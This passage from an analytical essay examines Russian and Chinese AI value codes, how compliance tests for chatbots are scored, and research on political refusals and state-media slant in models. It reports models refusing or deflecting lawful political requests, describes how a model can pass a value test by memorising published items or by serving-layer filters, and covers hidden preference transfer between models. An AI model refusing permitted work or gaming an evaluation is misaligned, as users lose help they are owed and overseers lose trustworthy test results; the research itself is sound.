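| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The question bank for the first test covers 31 risks, including eight violations of core socialist values and nine forms of discrimination. The rest concern business practices, individuals' legal rights, and accuracy and reliability in specialised services. Human reviewers, keyword lists and classifiers each check a sample of the model's answers, and at least 90% must pass under each method.

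The standard is formally a recommendation, but it describes how to carry out the security assessment that public chatbots need. A company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, so the developer may both write the questions and mark the answers.

The technical document's 5% limit on refusals applies only to the third question bank, though some press reports in 2024 described it as 5% of all questions. This bank covers subjects a model should be able to discuss, including China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroes, as well as personal matters such as age, occupation and health. A developer therefore can't pass by training a model to avoid everything sensitive. The limit helps users who want an ordinary answer about history or health, but it also pushes companies to train models to give approved answers instead of refusing, because answers about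 the political system must still satisfy the content rules.

The published thresholds have not made the outcome predictable. The regulator also tests models itself, and an employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its competitors for advice and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. This uncertainty may explain why companies reportedly keep at least 5,000 refusal prompts when the document requires only 500.

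Chinese providers must also keep their question banks up to date, while the Russian draft would limit updates to one a year. Frequent changes make a bank harder to memorise, but they also make scores harder to compare from year to year.

### Whether anyone can measure "high moral ideals"

The most common technical objection to the Russian scheme is that its terms are too abstract to measure. SecurityLab calls this the main unsolved problem and gives civic-mindedness, justice and historical memory as examples. A column by Pskov News Feed, *Нейросеть, вы духовная?* (2026), asks how many points a model would get for patriotism, and what a wrong answer about historical memory would look like. "High moral ideals" is even harder to measure, because the phrase does not specify any ideals.

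Survey researchers have measured national pride for decades by asking people how proud they are of their country, and a test author can produce a score for patriotism in a similar way. It is much harder to show that the score measures patriotism rather than agreement with the author. Suppose a model produces the answer that people who expose corruption in the army are serving their country. One author could treat this as a good answer about civic duty and another as disloyalty, and both could quote the decree in support.

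SecurityLab reports that experts interviewed by Vedomosti proposed a fixed set of test queries, requirements for reproducible results and rules for retesting a model after an update. These proposals would make the test more reliable. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a tester should ask each question several times and record the model's exact version and settings. A fixed set of queries would also stop an examiner from giving a disfavoured company harder questions. But the proposals would make the test just as reliable if its reference answers were badly chosen.

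Retesting matters especially for national models. Under the draft rules, their developers must be able to retrain them freely even if this changes how the models work, according to Prime's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). A company could therefore retrain its model after it passes the test, and press accounts of the draft do not mention a duty to test it again.

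### How a failing model can pass

An automatic judge makes mistakes even with perfect reference answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pass mark is 90% and only 88% of a model's answers are good, so it should fail. If the judge passes 30% of the bad answers and fails 1% of the good ones, the model scores about 90.7% and passes.

Out of 1,000 answers, 120 are bad and 880 are good. The judge catches 84 of the bad answers and wrongly fails about 9 of the good ones:

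measured failure rate = (0.12 × 0.70) + (0.88 × 0.01) = 0.0928, or about 9.3%

The model therefore scores 90.7% and passes. With this judge, any model that actually fails up to about 13% of the items would be expected to pass.

A judge can also be too strict. If it caught 95% of bad answers but wrongly failed 5% of good ones, a model that actually fails 6% of the items would appear to fail 10.4%. The model would miss the same pass mark, and its developer would lose the status because of the judge's errors.

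Chance is another source of error. If the institute drew 1,000 questions at random from a very large bank, the model in the first example would pass about four times in five. If the developer could retake the test with a new sample, the model would almost certainly pass within two attempts. The rules therefore need to limit retakes or combine the results of all attempts.

The remedy for a faulty judge is fairly simple. People re-mark a random sample of the answers that the judge passed and another of those it failed, which gives an estimate of both kinds of error. The tester can then correct the score:

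true failure rate = (measured rate − false alarms) ÷ (1 − missed failures − false alarms)

In the example, this is (0.0928 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.01), which again gives 12%. Without this check, a difference of one or two points around the pass mark means very little.

The correction assumes that the people who re-mark the answers know which ones are bad. This is realistic for a question about the penalty for theft. But if half the markers accept an answer about corruption in the army and half reject it, there is no agreed failure rate to correct towards. An evaluator model would hide this disagreement because it produces one verdict for each answer, and its verdicts would also reflect whatever values it acquired in training.

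### What a pass would show

A pass would show that a system gave acceptable answers to a particular set of questions when the institute asked them. It would be weaker evidence of the values the system acts on elsewhere, for three main reasons.

First, developers can train on the published items. A model trained on the question about the engineer may reproduce the reference answer but give different advice to a nurse in the same position. A tester can check for this by rewording the questions. If a model scored 96% on the published items and 78% on reworded versions (again, invented figures), it would mostly have memorized the answers. The closed set proposed in August would have allowed this comparison.

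Second, the institute would test the model through its API, so the model could pass only because of a filter in the serving layer. The certificate would then not hold if a ministry ran the same weights without that filter. Disclosing the architecture doesn't solve this, because a network's general design does not show what the model learned in training.

Third, test questions often make the value obvious. A model may praise strong families when asked for its view of marriage, but still help a 24-year-old budget for a flat without mentioning their parents. The second conversation is much closer to what users do. Testers could include more such tasks, such as writing a children's story or planning a career, but the reference answers would be harder to write and more open to dispute.

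An official could fairly argue that learned answers are good enough if they carry over to the questions people really ask, because the state cares about what users read, not what happens inside a network. But Putin complained that a model passes on foreign values quietly, in conversations where nobody has asked about values. A test made up of direct questions about patriotism would provide little evidence about those conversations.

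### The same doubt about fairness and neutrality

Tests of fairness have similar weaknesses. In BBQ, a widely used set of questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, a model reads about people from different social groups and must say, for example, which of them committed a crime. When the text doesn't contain enough information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A developer can train a model to give this answer without changing how it ranks job applications. Hofmann and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English, even though the same models described African Americans favourably when asked directly and would have passed a fairness test that relied on direct questions.

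Someone also has to choose the content of a neutrality test. In November 2025 Anthropic published a method that gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and uses a second model to judge whether the first helps equally well with both. This method has an advantage over a test with fixed opinions because it doesn't need an official answer on the policy. But whoever writes the test still decides which issues have two legitimate sides, and the questions are public, so developers can train on them. A US agency that accepted such a score as proof of "ideological neutrality" would depend on those choices as much as a Russian official depends on the reference answers for patriotism.

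Fairness has a practical advantage in testing because an examiner can send a model the same job application twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's, and see whether the ranking changes. Nobody has to write a reference answer, and a critic with access to the system can repeat the experiment with new applications. People may still disagree about whether fairness requires more than this kind of equal treatment. A test of "high moral ideals" has no obvious detail to change, so its result depends far more on who wrote the reference answer.

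## What models built under different regimes have been found to do

A developer may deliberately restrict a model's political output, usually by training it to refuse or by adding filters. A model can also absorb a political slant from its training text without anybody at the company intending it, because a government controls much of what people publish in a language. This difference matters when judging a code, because a preservation clause is addressed to developers. The clause could plausibly explain a deliberate restriction, but it cannot change what newspapers printed ten years before a company collected its training data.

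### Identical requests about different places

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese and American models by sending them requests that were identical except for the place named. This controlled for general caution, which can also raise a model's refusal count. They tested ten models: four from US companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two small models with publicly downloadable weights, one from each country.

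In each request, an ordinary citizen asked for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. The requests covered 18 policies, from the minimum wage to rules on online speech. For each policy, the researchers varied the setting (China, a foreign democracy or a pair of invented towns) and whether the user supported or opposed the government's policy. They also varied whether the user wanted to organise other people, for example in a petition or a one-day strike, or to research and write alone. Liu and colleagues describe the requests to organise as having high collective-action potential. The combinations produced 216 political requests, and the researchers added 12 about non-political activities such as a book drive for a library.

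The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the English-language requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented towns. After adjustment for the other features, the gap between China and the foreign settings was about 62 percentage points. The same models received the same requests in each setting, so general caution can't explain the gap. Kimi drew up a practical plan for a petition in Canada, but when the researchers changed the cities to Chinese ones, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

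The purpose of the request mattered too. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three settings:

| The user's view of the policy | Research or writing alone | Organising other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Organising raised refusals by 27.1 points on average, and opposing the government raised them by 15.0. The models were therefore more likely to refuse a request to help organise a peaceful event in support of the government than a request to help one person write against it. For non-political activities, organising raised refusals by only 8 points.

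Liu and colleagues had predicted this from earlier research on Chinese social media. Censors there left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could help people act together. This distinction is useful to a government because it can learn from criticism where officials are failing, while any crowd can become a threat, whatever brought it together.

The models only partly follow the distinction between criticising the government and organising people against it. They refused about 42% of the requests that opposed the government without organising anyone. This is an average over all three settings, so the rate for China is probably higher. To find out whether the models could not tell the difference, the researchers asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled solitary criticism as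 non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Doubao refused to classify most of the requests about political organising in China.

The models can therefore distinguish criticism from mobilisation, so their refusal of both must have another cause. The company's incentives may explain it, since a provider may face penalties for an answer it should have blocked but loses little by blocking a harmless one. Safety training on other subjects might also have made the models refuse political requests, or the training text might be responsible. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

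When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had almost the same effect, at 29.2 points. The effect of naming China shrank by about 42 points, to roughly 20, partly because the models deflected more, for example by giving heavily qualified advice or recommending official channels. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap between China and other places, but it remained smaller than in English. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would miss much of the restriction that Chinese users encounter.

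The American models showed a milder version of the same pattern. They refused 22.9% of requests set in China, none set in foreign democracies and 0.3% of those set in invented towns. They were also more reluctant to help people organise against the government than in support of it. China's rules on generative AI do not explain this, because the American companies did not build their models to satisfy the Chinese regulator. The models' training text may have contributed, or the models may have treated a protest in China as dangerous for the user.

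The study's evidence for a difference between the two countries' models is much weaker than its evidence for a difference between places. Liu and colleagues tested the models on 58 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and US refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But with only eight models, chance could easily produce this. There are 70 ways to divide the eight into two groups of four, and about 17 of them give a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). When the researchers dropped GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive US models, the difference fell to −0.9 points.

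This leaves good evidence that these Chinese models treat China as a special case, but little evidence that Chinese models as a group are unusually strict about politics in general. The study also cannot show that Chinese regulation is the cause, because a model's country of origin also determines much of its training data, its developers and their methods, and these were not randomly assigned. Two AI systems coded the answers, but their verdicts agreed closely with those of human coders on a sample of 480.

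### Refusals and false answers about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested whether Chinese models withhold information that the Chinese government is known to censor. They wrote 145 questions about events that censors had removed from social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put each question 100 times to each of nine models from 2023 and 2025.

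When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%. But Pan and Xu chose subjects that China was already known to censor strictly, so their figures apply to those subjects and not to politics as a whole.

The researchers also counted answers that missed every key fact. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models, though Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. This could be the kind of mistake all language models make, rather than something the developer wanted. A reader who has never heard of Liu would find this error harder to notice than a refusal.

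A model may also answer fully and take the state's side. *DeepSeek for healthcare* (2026) describes DeepSeek's answer to a question about lead poisoning in the Chinese province of Shaanxi, where parents had protested. The model supported suppressing the protests and restricting press coverage "to prevent the spread of false information that may cause unnecessary social panic". This is a single example, but a test that counted only refusals would record the answer as helpful.

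Pan and Xu considered several explanations besides government censorship for the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If the training text were mainly responsible, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese, but for each model the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If weaker technology or different customers were responsible, the gap should also appear on less sensitive topics. The gap was much smaller on 30 such topics, which Chinese search results covered openly.

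The timing also hints that regulation played a role. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was based on a version from before August 2023, when China's measures on generative AI took effect. The other three came later. If regulation explains the difference, it was probably the binding measures rather than the voluntary Ethical Norms, which had been in effect since 2021. But this rests on one early model, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu make no causal claim.

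The restrictions seem fairly narrow. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that Chinese models still leaned towards American values on general surveys. A company can evidently block questions about dissidents without giving its model a distinctively Chinese outlook on other topics.

### What models absorb from state-controlled text

The best evidence on training data comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They began with China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes some articles that many newspapers then print. The researchers collected about 530,000 of these scripted articles and added nearly 200,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

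The first study searched for state material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state material, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

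Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so the second study tested whether the models could complete distinctive 20-word phrases from the state material when given the first ten words. OpenAI and Anthropic models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The state phrases were therefore probably in their training data.

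A model can memorise a slogan without favouring its author, so the third study tested directly whether training on scripted articles makes a model more favourable to the Chinese government. The researchers trained three copies of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each on a different kind of Chinese text: scripted articles, unscripted articles on the same topics from state-controlled newspapers, and ordinary web text. All three became more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After only 6,400 of them, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

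The original model answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?" A copy retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy whose socialist system reflected "people's democracy", while a copy trained on ordinary web text still called China an autocracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread mainly to Japanese and, less so, to Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese.

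This is the only one of these studies that changed the training text and measured the result. Its weakness is that Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese, so a few thousand articles may have affected it more than they would a large commercial model trained on far more.

The fourth study therefore compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of cases. For questions about other subjects, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, as they would by chance. An AI judge found the same pattern in four models, and it was stronger in the larger ones (84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus against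 68.8% for Claude Sonnet).

The fifth study repeated this comparison with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers to Chinese prompts were again more favourable. No Chinese regulator had approved these models and no Chinese company had trained them, so restrictions that a developer added to please Beijing can't easily explain the result.

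The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. The researchers chose languages with at least 70% of their speakers in a single country, such as Vietnamese, Polish and Turkmen, because a government has more influence over the text in such a language. They asked about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

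The result for the 37 countries is a correlation. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and their citizens may sincerely write more warmly about their governments. A warmer answer in Vietnamese than in English could also partly reflect unusually harsh English-language coverage of Vietnam. Waight and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using Chinese and Spanish as the comparison languages instead, and the results were consistent. Neither Russia nor China is among the 37 countries.

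The models in the original studies are now old, but on the companion website Waight and colleagues have used current models to repeat the tests of memorised phrases, of Chinese against English, and of the 37 countries, and the findings held. They acknowledge that a company could remove the difference between languages, for example by having a model translate every question into English first. Users would then get the same answer in each language, but it could still be influenced by whichever institutions wrote most of the training text.

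In a smaller analysis of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities, like states, shape what models say in their national languages, an influence few people would object to. The same mechanism works for any institution that publishes a lot of free, consistent text in a language with little other text.

### How much of the web is state media

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues published a dataset that gives a better idea of which languages are exposed to state media. They searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages for training models, for state media websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They define state media broadly enough to include both the BBC and Russia's RT, then use a monitoring project's ratings to separate editorially independent outlets from controlled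 ones.

| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |

Small languages dominate the list because they have few other pages. This may benefit Māori and Nynorsk, since independent public broadcasters supply good text that is hard to find elsewhere. State media adds a good deal of government material to the Uyghur and Belarusian data, but a developer who removed all state media would lose a large part of the data available in those languages.

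The share is only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. Waight and colleagues found 1.64% for Chinese, but they also counted copies on other sites, while Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. If only 12% of the copies Waight and colleagues found come from known government or news sites, those sites account for about 0.2% of all documents, close to the newer figure. The Russian figure may therefore also leave out many copies.

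State media's share of English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. The first big shift came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The second came in 2024, mainly because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages. They did so to protect their work, while state outlets that want as many readers as possible continued to allow the programs. No one has shown that any government planned the 2024 change.

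The rise to 93% depends partly on which ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%, which is smaller but still large.

State media can also influence a chatbot after training if the chatbot searches the web before answering. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and four older models. When the models could consult a country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreigners. The study also compared answers with Wikipedia, a convenient benchmark that doesn't settle who owns a territory. Agreement with it fell in eight of the 16 combinations of model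 and source and rose in two.

### What researchers have measured in Russian models

The evidence on Russia is thinner. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of about 156,000 answers were refusals. YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The researchers also looked for silent omissions, such as a description of Stalin that left out accusations most other models included. Models usually showed one form of restriction, rarely both.

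A company may have its own reasons for keeping a chatbot silent. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that in May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, who heads Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Yandex's assistant Alice and VKontakte's Marusia avoided questions about the war. The assistants would not discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the killing of civilians in Bucha, and Fadeyev pointed out that ChatGPT did answer. The Lithuanian outlet Respublica quotes an explanation from the developers' side: "if we answered badly, we would most likely be banned altogether".

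Anna Ryzhova of the University of Passau, who published an article on Russia's AI strategy in October 2026, said on a Meduza podcast that GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI still refuse even innocent questions about Putin, including whether he is a good leader. This is an expert's observation, not a refusal rate, but it fits the results of Noels and colleagues.

An article in The Kyiv Independent reports its author's test of six models on seven well-documented facts of the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused 86% of the questions in English. Respublica gives the same percentages for seven Kremlin narratives and adds that Alice refused no questions in Russian, but its figures appear to come from the same test, so they aren't independent confirmation.

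The 86% figure represents six of seven answers, so one different answer would change it by 14 points. The contrast between languages is still too large to dismiss. It is also hard to reconcile with Fadeyev's complaint and with the high refusal rates in Russian that Noels and colleagues measured. Yandex may have changed the product between the tests, or Alice may treat a question about a massacre differently from one about a politician. The Kyiv Independent's author calls Russian AI a cognitive weapon, but the test can't support that claim about intent, because a company afraid of prosecution could produce the same answers.

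An informal experiment suggests that the Russian restrictions may be mostly in Sberbank's service rather than in the model itself. In *Iva's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Iva reported running the published weights of GigaChat 3 without that service and asking 21 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in Russia. The model refused two in English and three in Russian, and only three of the Russian answers had a pro-Russian slant. Alibaba's Qwen, which Iva reached through an independent hosting company, slanted 19 of 21 answers on Chinese subjects towards the Communist Party in each language.

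Another AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But if the GigaChat model answers most sensitive questions when run directly from its weights, while the public product refuses harmless ones, many of the restrictions are probably in the software around the model. Qwen's slant seems to be in the weights, so it could carry over to products that other companies build from them. Yandex used Qwen weights for YandexGPT 5 Pro, so a Russian assistant might have inherited Chinese positions on Chinese politics, though nobody appears to have tested this.

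Respublica reports that a Russian state academy has also ranked models, by their commitment to "ideological sovereignty", and that Alice came first for agreement with national values. The answers that the Kyiv Independent counted as failures might therefore have helped Alice score well in the academy's ranking.

### Western makers and their models

Models built outside authoritarian states also show slant. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from the United States, Europe, Israel, China, Russia and the Arab world. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the UN's official languages it supported. They then showed each model its own descriptions and asked how positively each one portrayed the person. This method is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire,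 but the score depends on both what a model writes and how it interprets its own text.

Western models described people who stood for equality, minority groups, multiculturalism and human rights particularly favourably. American models responding in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models responding in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave more favourable descriptions of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both sets of models favour the people whom their own societies tend to admire, though a reader may well think one of these groups deserves the better description.

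Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. On this measure, the OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more positive about the United States and Europe than Baidu's model, which favoured China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one.

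The political differences between Alibaba's and Baidu's models are hard to explain by government alone, because both companies work under the same Chinese rules. Regulation may set limits, but companies have room to choose within them.

Some of the most extreme results came from small models. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was an outlier at the progressive end, and Jais and Silma, two models designed for Arabic, were at the conservative end. Noels and colleagues, who later used the same data, excluded the smallest models because these often invented facts or did not recognise the people they described. Values probably explain part of the gap between Teuken and Silma, but the models' small size may exaggerate it.

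Buyl and colleagues collected their data in late 2024 and did not try to identify the causes. The general picture is supported by an older study, *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and found that most came out left of centre, and that a modest amount of further training on political text could move a model elsewhere on the spectrum. So a Western company that leaves its model alone still gives users a political outlook, and it could change that outlook with little extra training.

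Restrictions occur in Western products too. Noels and colleagues tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off and again with the default settings ordinary users get. With the filters on, it refused most often when asked about American figures. Google may have been trying to avoid controversy in its home market, where no law required the refusals. The motive differs from fear of a Russian court, but the result is similar for an American who wants information about a senator.

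### Whether the codes caused any of this

None of these researchers compared models from before and after a state adopted an ethics code, or models from companies that signed one with models from companies that didn't. The effect of the codes themselves is unmeasured, so it might be small or nonexistent.

The ethics codes are unlikely to be the main cause of these restrictions, because they do not prohibit the restricted content. China's Ethical Norms contain nothing against lawful petitions, let alone ones that support the government. Russia's code does not forbid questions about Putin or discussion of Bucha. Binding rules are a more likely cause. The Chinese regulator pays special attention to services capable of social mobilisation, which is close to what Liu and colleagues found models refusing to help with, and Russian criminal law punishes statements about the war.

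Even the binding rules don't explain the whole pattern, because companies restrict more than the texts require. The refusal of solitary criticism in China and the silence that Fadeyev complained about both look like caution. That caution is not really a separate cause, because companies are careful when they expect punishment, and vague rules with severe penalties make them more careful. A voluntary code without penalties gives them much less to fear.

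The causal evidence is strongest for media control, because of the experiment with Llama 2. Media control also affects models from companies that signed no Chinese code, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their models still gave more favorable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese. This would have happened even if no state had published AI principles, as long as Chinese newspapers had printed the same articles.

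The effect of language is harder to separate from other influences. The Russian magazine Profile reported in August 2026 on a Russian study in which the language of a question affected the answer more than the choice of model did. Pan and Xu found that the model's origin mattered more than language for refusals on Chinese politics. Both findings can hold if answers mainly reflect the slant of texts in the question's language, while refusals mainly reflect the company's decisions about what to block. But those texts also reflect jokes, manners and sincere beliefs, so a difference between Russian and English answers isn't by itself evidence of propaganda.

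A larger gap is that the studies don't cover traditions, which much of the language in the codes is about protecting. They concern leaders, protests, wars and borders, so the evidence so far is about protecting governments. None of them tested everyday advice about family, marriage or religious custom, so they would not detect it if a company trained its model to steer a 24-year-old back to the family home.

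If the value checks in Russia's new rules begin on 1 March 2027 as planned, researchers could put the same questions to GigaChat and Alice AI before and after that date, and also to a Russian model whose maker does not seek state support. If only GigaChat and Alice AI changed, that would be much stronger evidence of the checks' effect than any comparison between countries. China's exemption for internal use would allow a similar test, because a company may run one set of weights for its own staff and offer another version to the public. Researchers should ask about ordinary family problems as well as politics, in more than one language.

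## Whether a state's code is a good alignment target

If researchers found that Russian models became more deferential to parents once the value checks began, whether that was a fault would depend on what a model should aim at when people disagree about how to live. The alternatives are easier to see in a harder family problem than moving out, such as a 22-year-old who writes that her parents have chosen a husband for her and that she wants to refuse without losing her family.

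In an arranged marriage the families choose but either partner may say no, while in a forced marriage at least one partner has not freely agreed. It's unclear from her message which she faces, so she may only be dreading an awkward conversation, or she may be in danger.

### Five targets for one request

A developer could train the model to follow the state's code, public opinion as measured by surveys, or the user's own wishes. It could also train the model to respect a human-rights floor, a minimum set of internationally recognised rights that the model won't help anyone breach. Or it could look for a way to produce rules that people who disagree could all accept. The differences are easier to see if the father asks the same model how to overcome his daughter's refusal.

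| Alignment target | Answer to the daughter | Answer to the father |
|---|---|---|
| The state's code | She may legally refuse; perhaps also advice on respecting family custom | Perhaps help with an appeal to family duty, within the law |
| Measured opinions | Whatever advice is typical of the population surveyed | The same view, whichever of them it favours |
| The user's wishes | Help with refusing in the way she prefers | Help with changing her mind, possibly by pressure |
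| A human-rights floor | Marriage requires her free consent; the rest is open | No help with threats or coercion |
| Fair agreement | Rules that parents and daughters could both accept in advance | The same rules |

A state's AI code may protect a daughter from a forced marriage better than its critics would expect. Russia's AI code puts national law first, and the Russian Family Code requires the voluntary consent of both partners. China's Civil Code prohibits marriages that other people impose. That rule goes back to the Marriage Law of 1950, which a new Communist government passed to abolish an old custom. A state's code protects the order the state wants, which can be recent and hostile to tradition. But China's Ethical Norms also call for compliance with "national or regional ethics", and in a district where families still arrange marriages, a developer could read this as a reason to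 defer to the custom.

Good advice also depends on more than the law. Human rights organisations have reported that Russian police returned women to the families they had fled in Chechnya. A model that told such a woman to rely on the police would describe the law correctly but could get her hurt.

The other targets have gaps too. A daughter in Dagestan might get different answers depending on whether the developer surveyed all of Russia, only Dagestan, or only women under 25. The user's wishes are the simplest target for her, but her father's assistant would be just as loyal to him, so this target needs an outside limit. The human-rights floor supplies one by ruling out forced marriage, but it gives little guidance beyond that, such as on whether she should at least meet the man.

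### Self-government and foreign values

Somebody has to choose a model's defaults, and at present it is usually an unelected company. A government has a better claim to speak for a country than a firm in California does, at least if citizens can replace the government. But this claim is stronger for laws than for advice. A parliament can set a minimum age for marriage without deciding what a friend or a chatbot should tell a woman about a particular suitor.

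The Russian leadership's argument is mainly about outside influence. Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023) reports that Putin accused Western models of xenophobia and of cancelling Russian culture. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* reports that two years later he said generative models could shape the "semantic space of entire countries". Telyashev reports that in his speech of 26 November 2026 he concluded that Russia must set its own standards for how its foundation models behave. According to Kommersant, he also warned that somebody abroad could switch off a foreign system or use it covertly, and recalled how foreign partners had left Russian businesses in difficulty.

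Much of this is reasonable, and people with no sympathy for the Kremlin share part of Putin's complaint. Buyl and colleagues found that Western models favour the people their own societies tend to admire, and users rarely know which training decisions produced an answer. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI writing tools can make the values in international users' texts more alike, and adds that models built for regional languages often still reflect American values, however fluent they are.

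Putin said that science had confirmed such fears during 2026, though he named no study in the reported remarks. He also said that a model can pass its preferences to another model of similar architecture through data, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин указал на опасность обученной на чужих ценностях ИИ-модели* (2026). Cloud, Le and colleagues had shown something close to this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They prompted a model to like owls and had it generate lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to like owls too. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or closely matched weights. For a Russian company that builds on Qwen, a Chinese model, the likelier source of hidden preferences is therefore another Qwen model.

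But the argument supports less than Putin wants, because if the danger is influence that users don't notice, a domestic model trained to favour the state's values is dangerous in the same way. Disclosure and choice would be a better remedy. Putin came close to proposing this, since he wanted phone owners to be able to choose between AI apps, including Russian ones, instead of finding a single foreign app already installed. Charter97's *Путин обвинил иностранный ИИ в навязывании россиянам «нетрадиционных» ценностей* (2026), from a Belarusian opposition outlet, puts the word "choice" in sceptical quotation marks. The scepticism has some basis, because Kommersant reports that in the same speech Putin spoke not only of preserving Russia's identity but also of proving the advantage of its values, which isn't needed to protect people from influence.

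### The value of what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, gives a better philosophical defence of preservation in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He starts from the claim that some existing things are valuable in themselves. Valuing such a thing partly means wanting that particular thing to continue, not merely wanting the world to contain as much value as possible. Somebody who would destroy it whenever a slightly better replacement became available doesn't value it in this sense. So we have a reason to keep existing valuable things, although other reasons can outweigh it. Cohen also allows for personal value, as when people cherish a thing because of its place in their lives.

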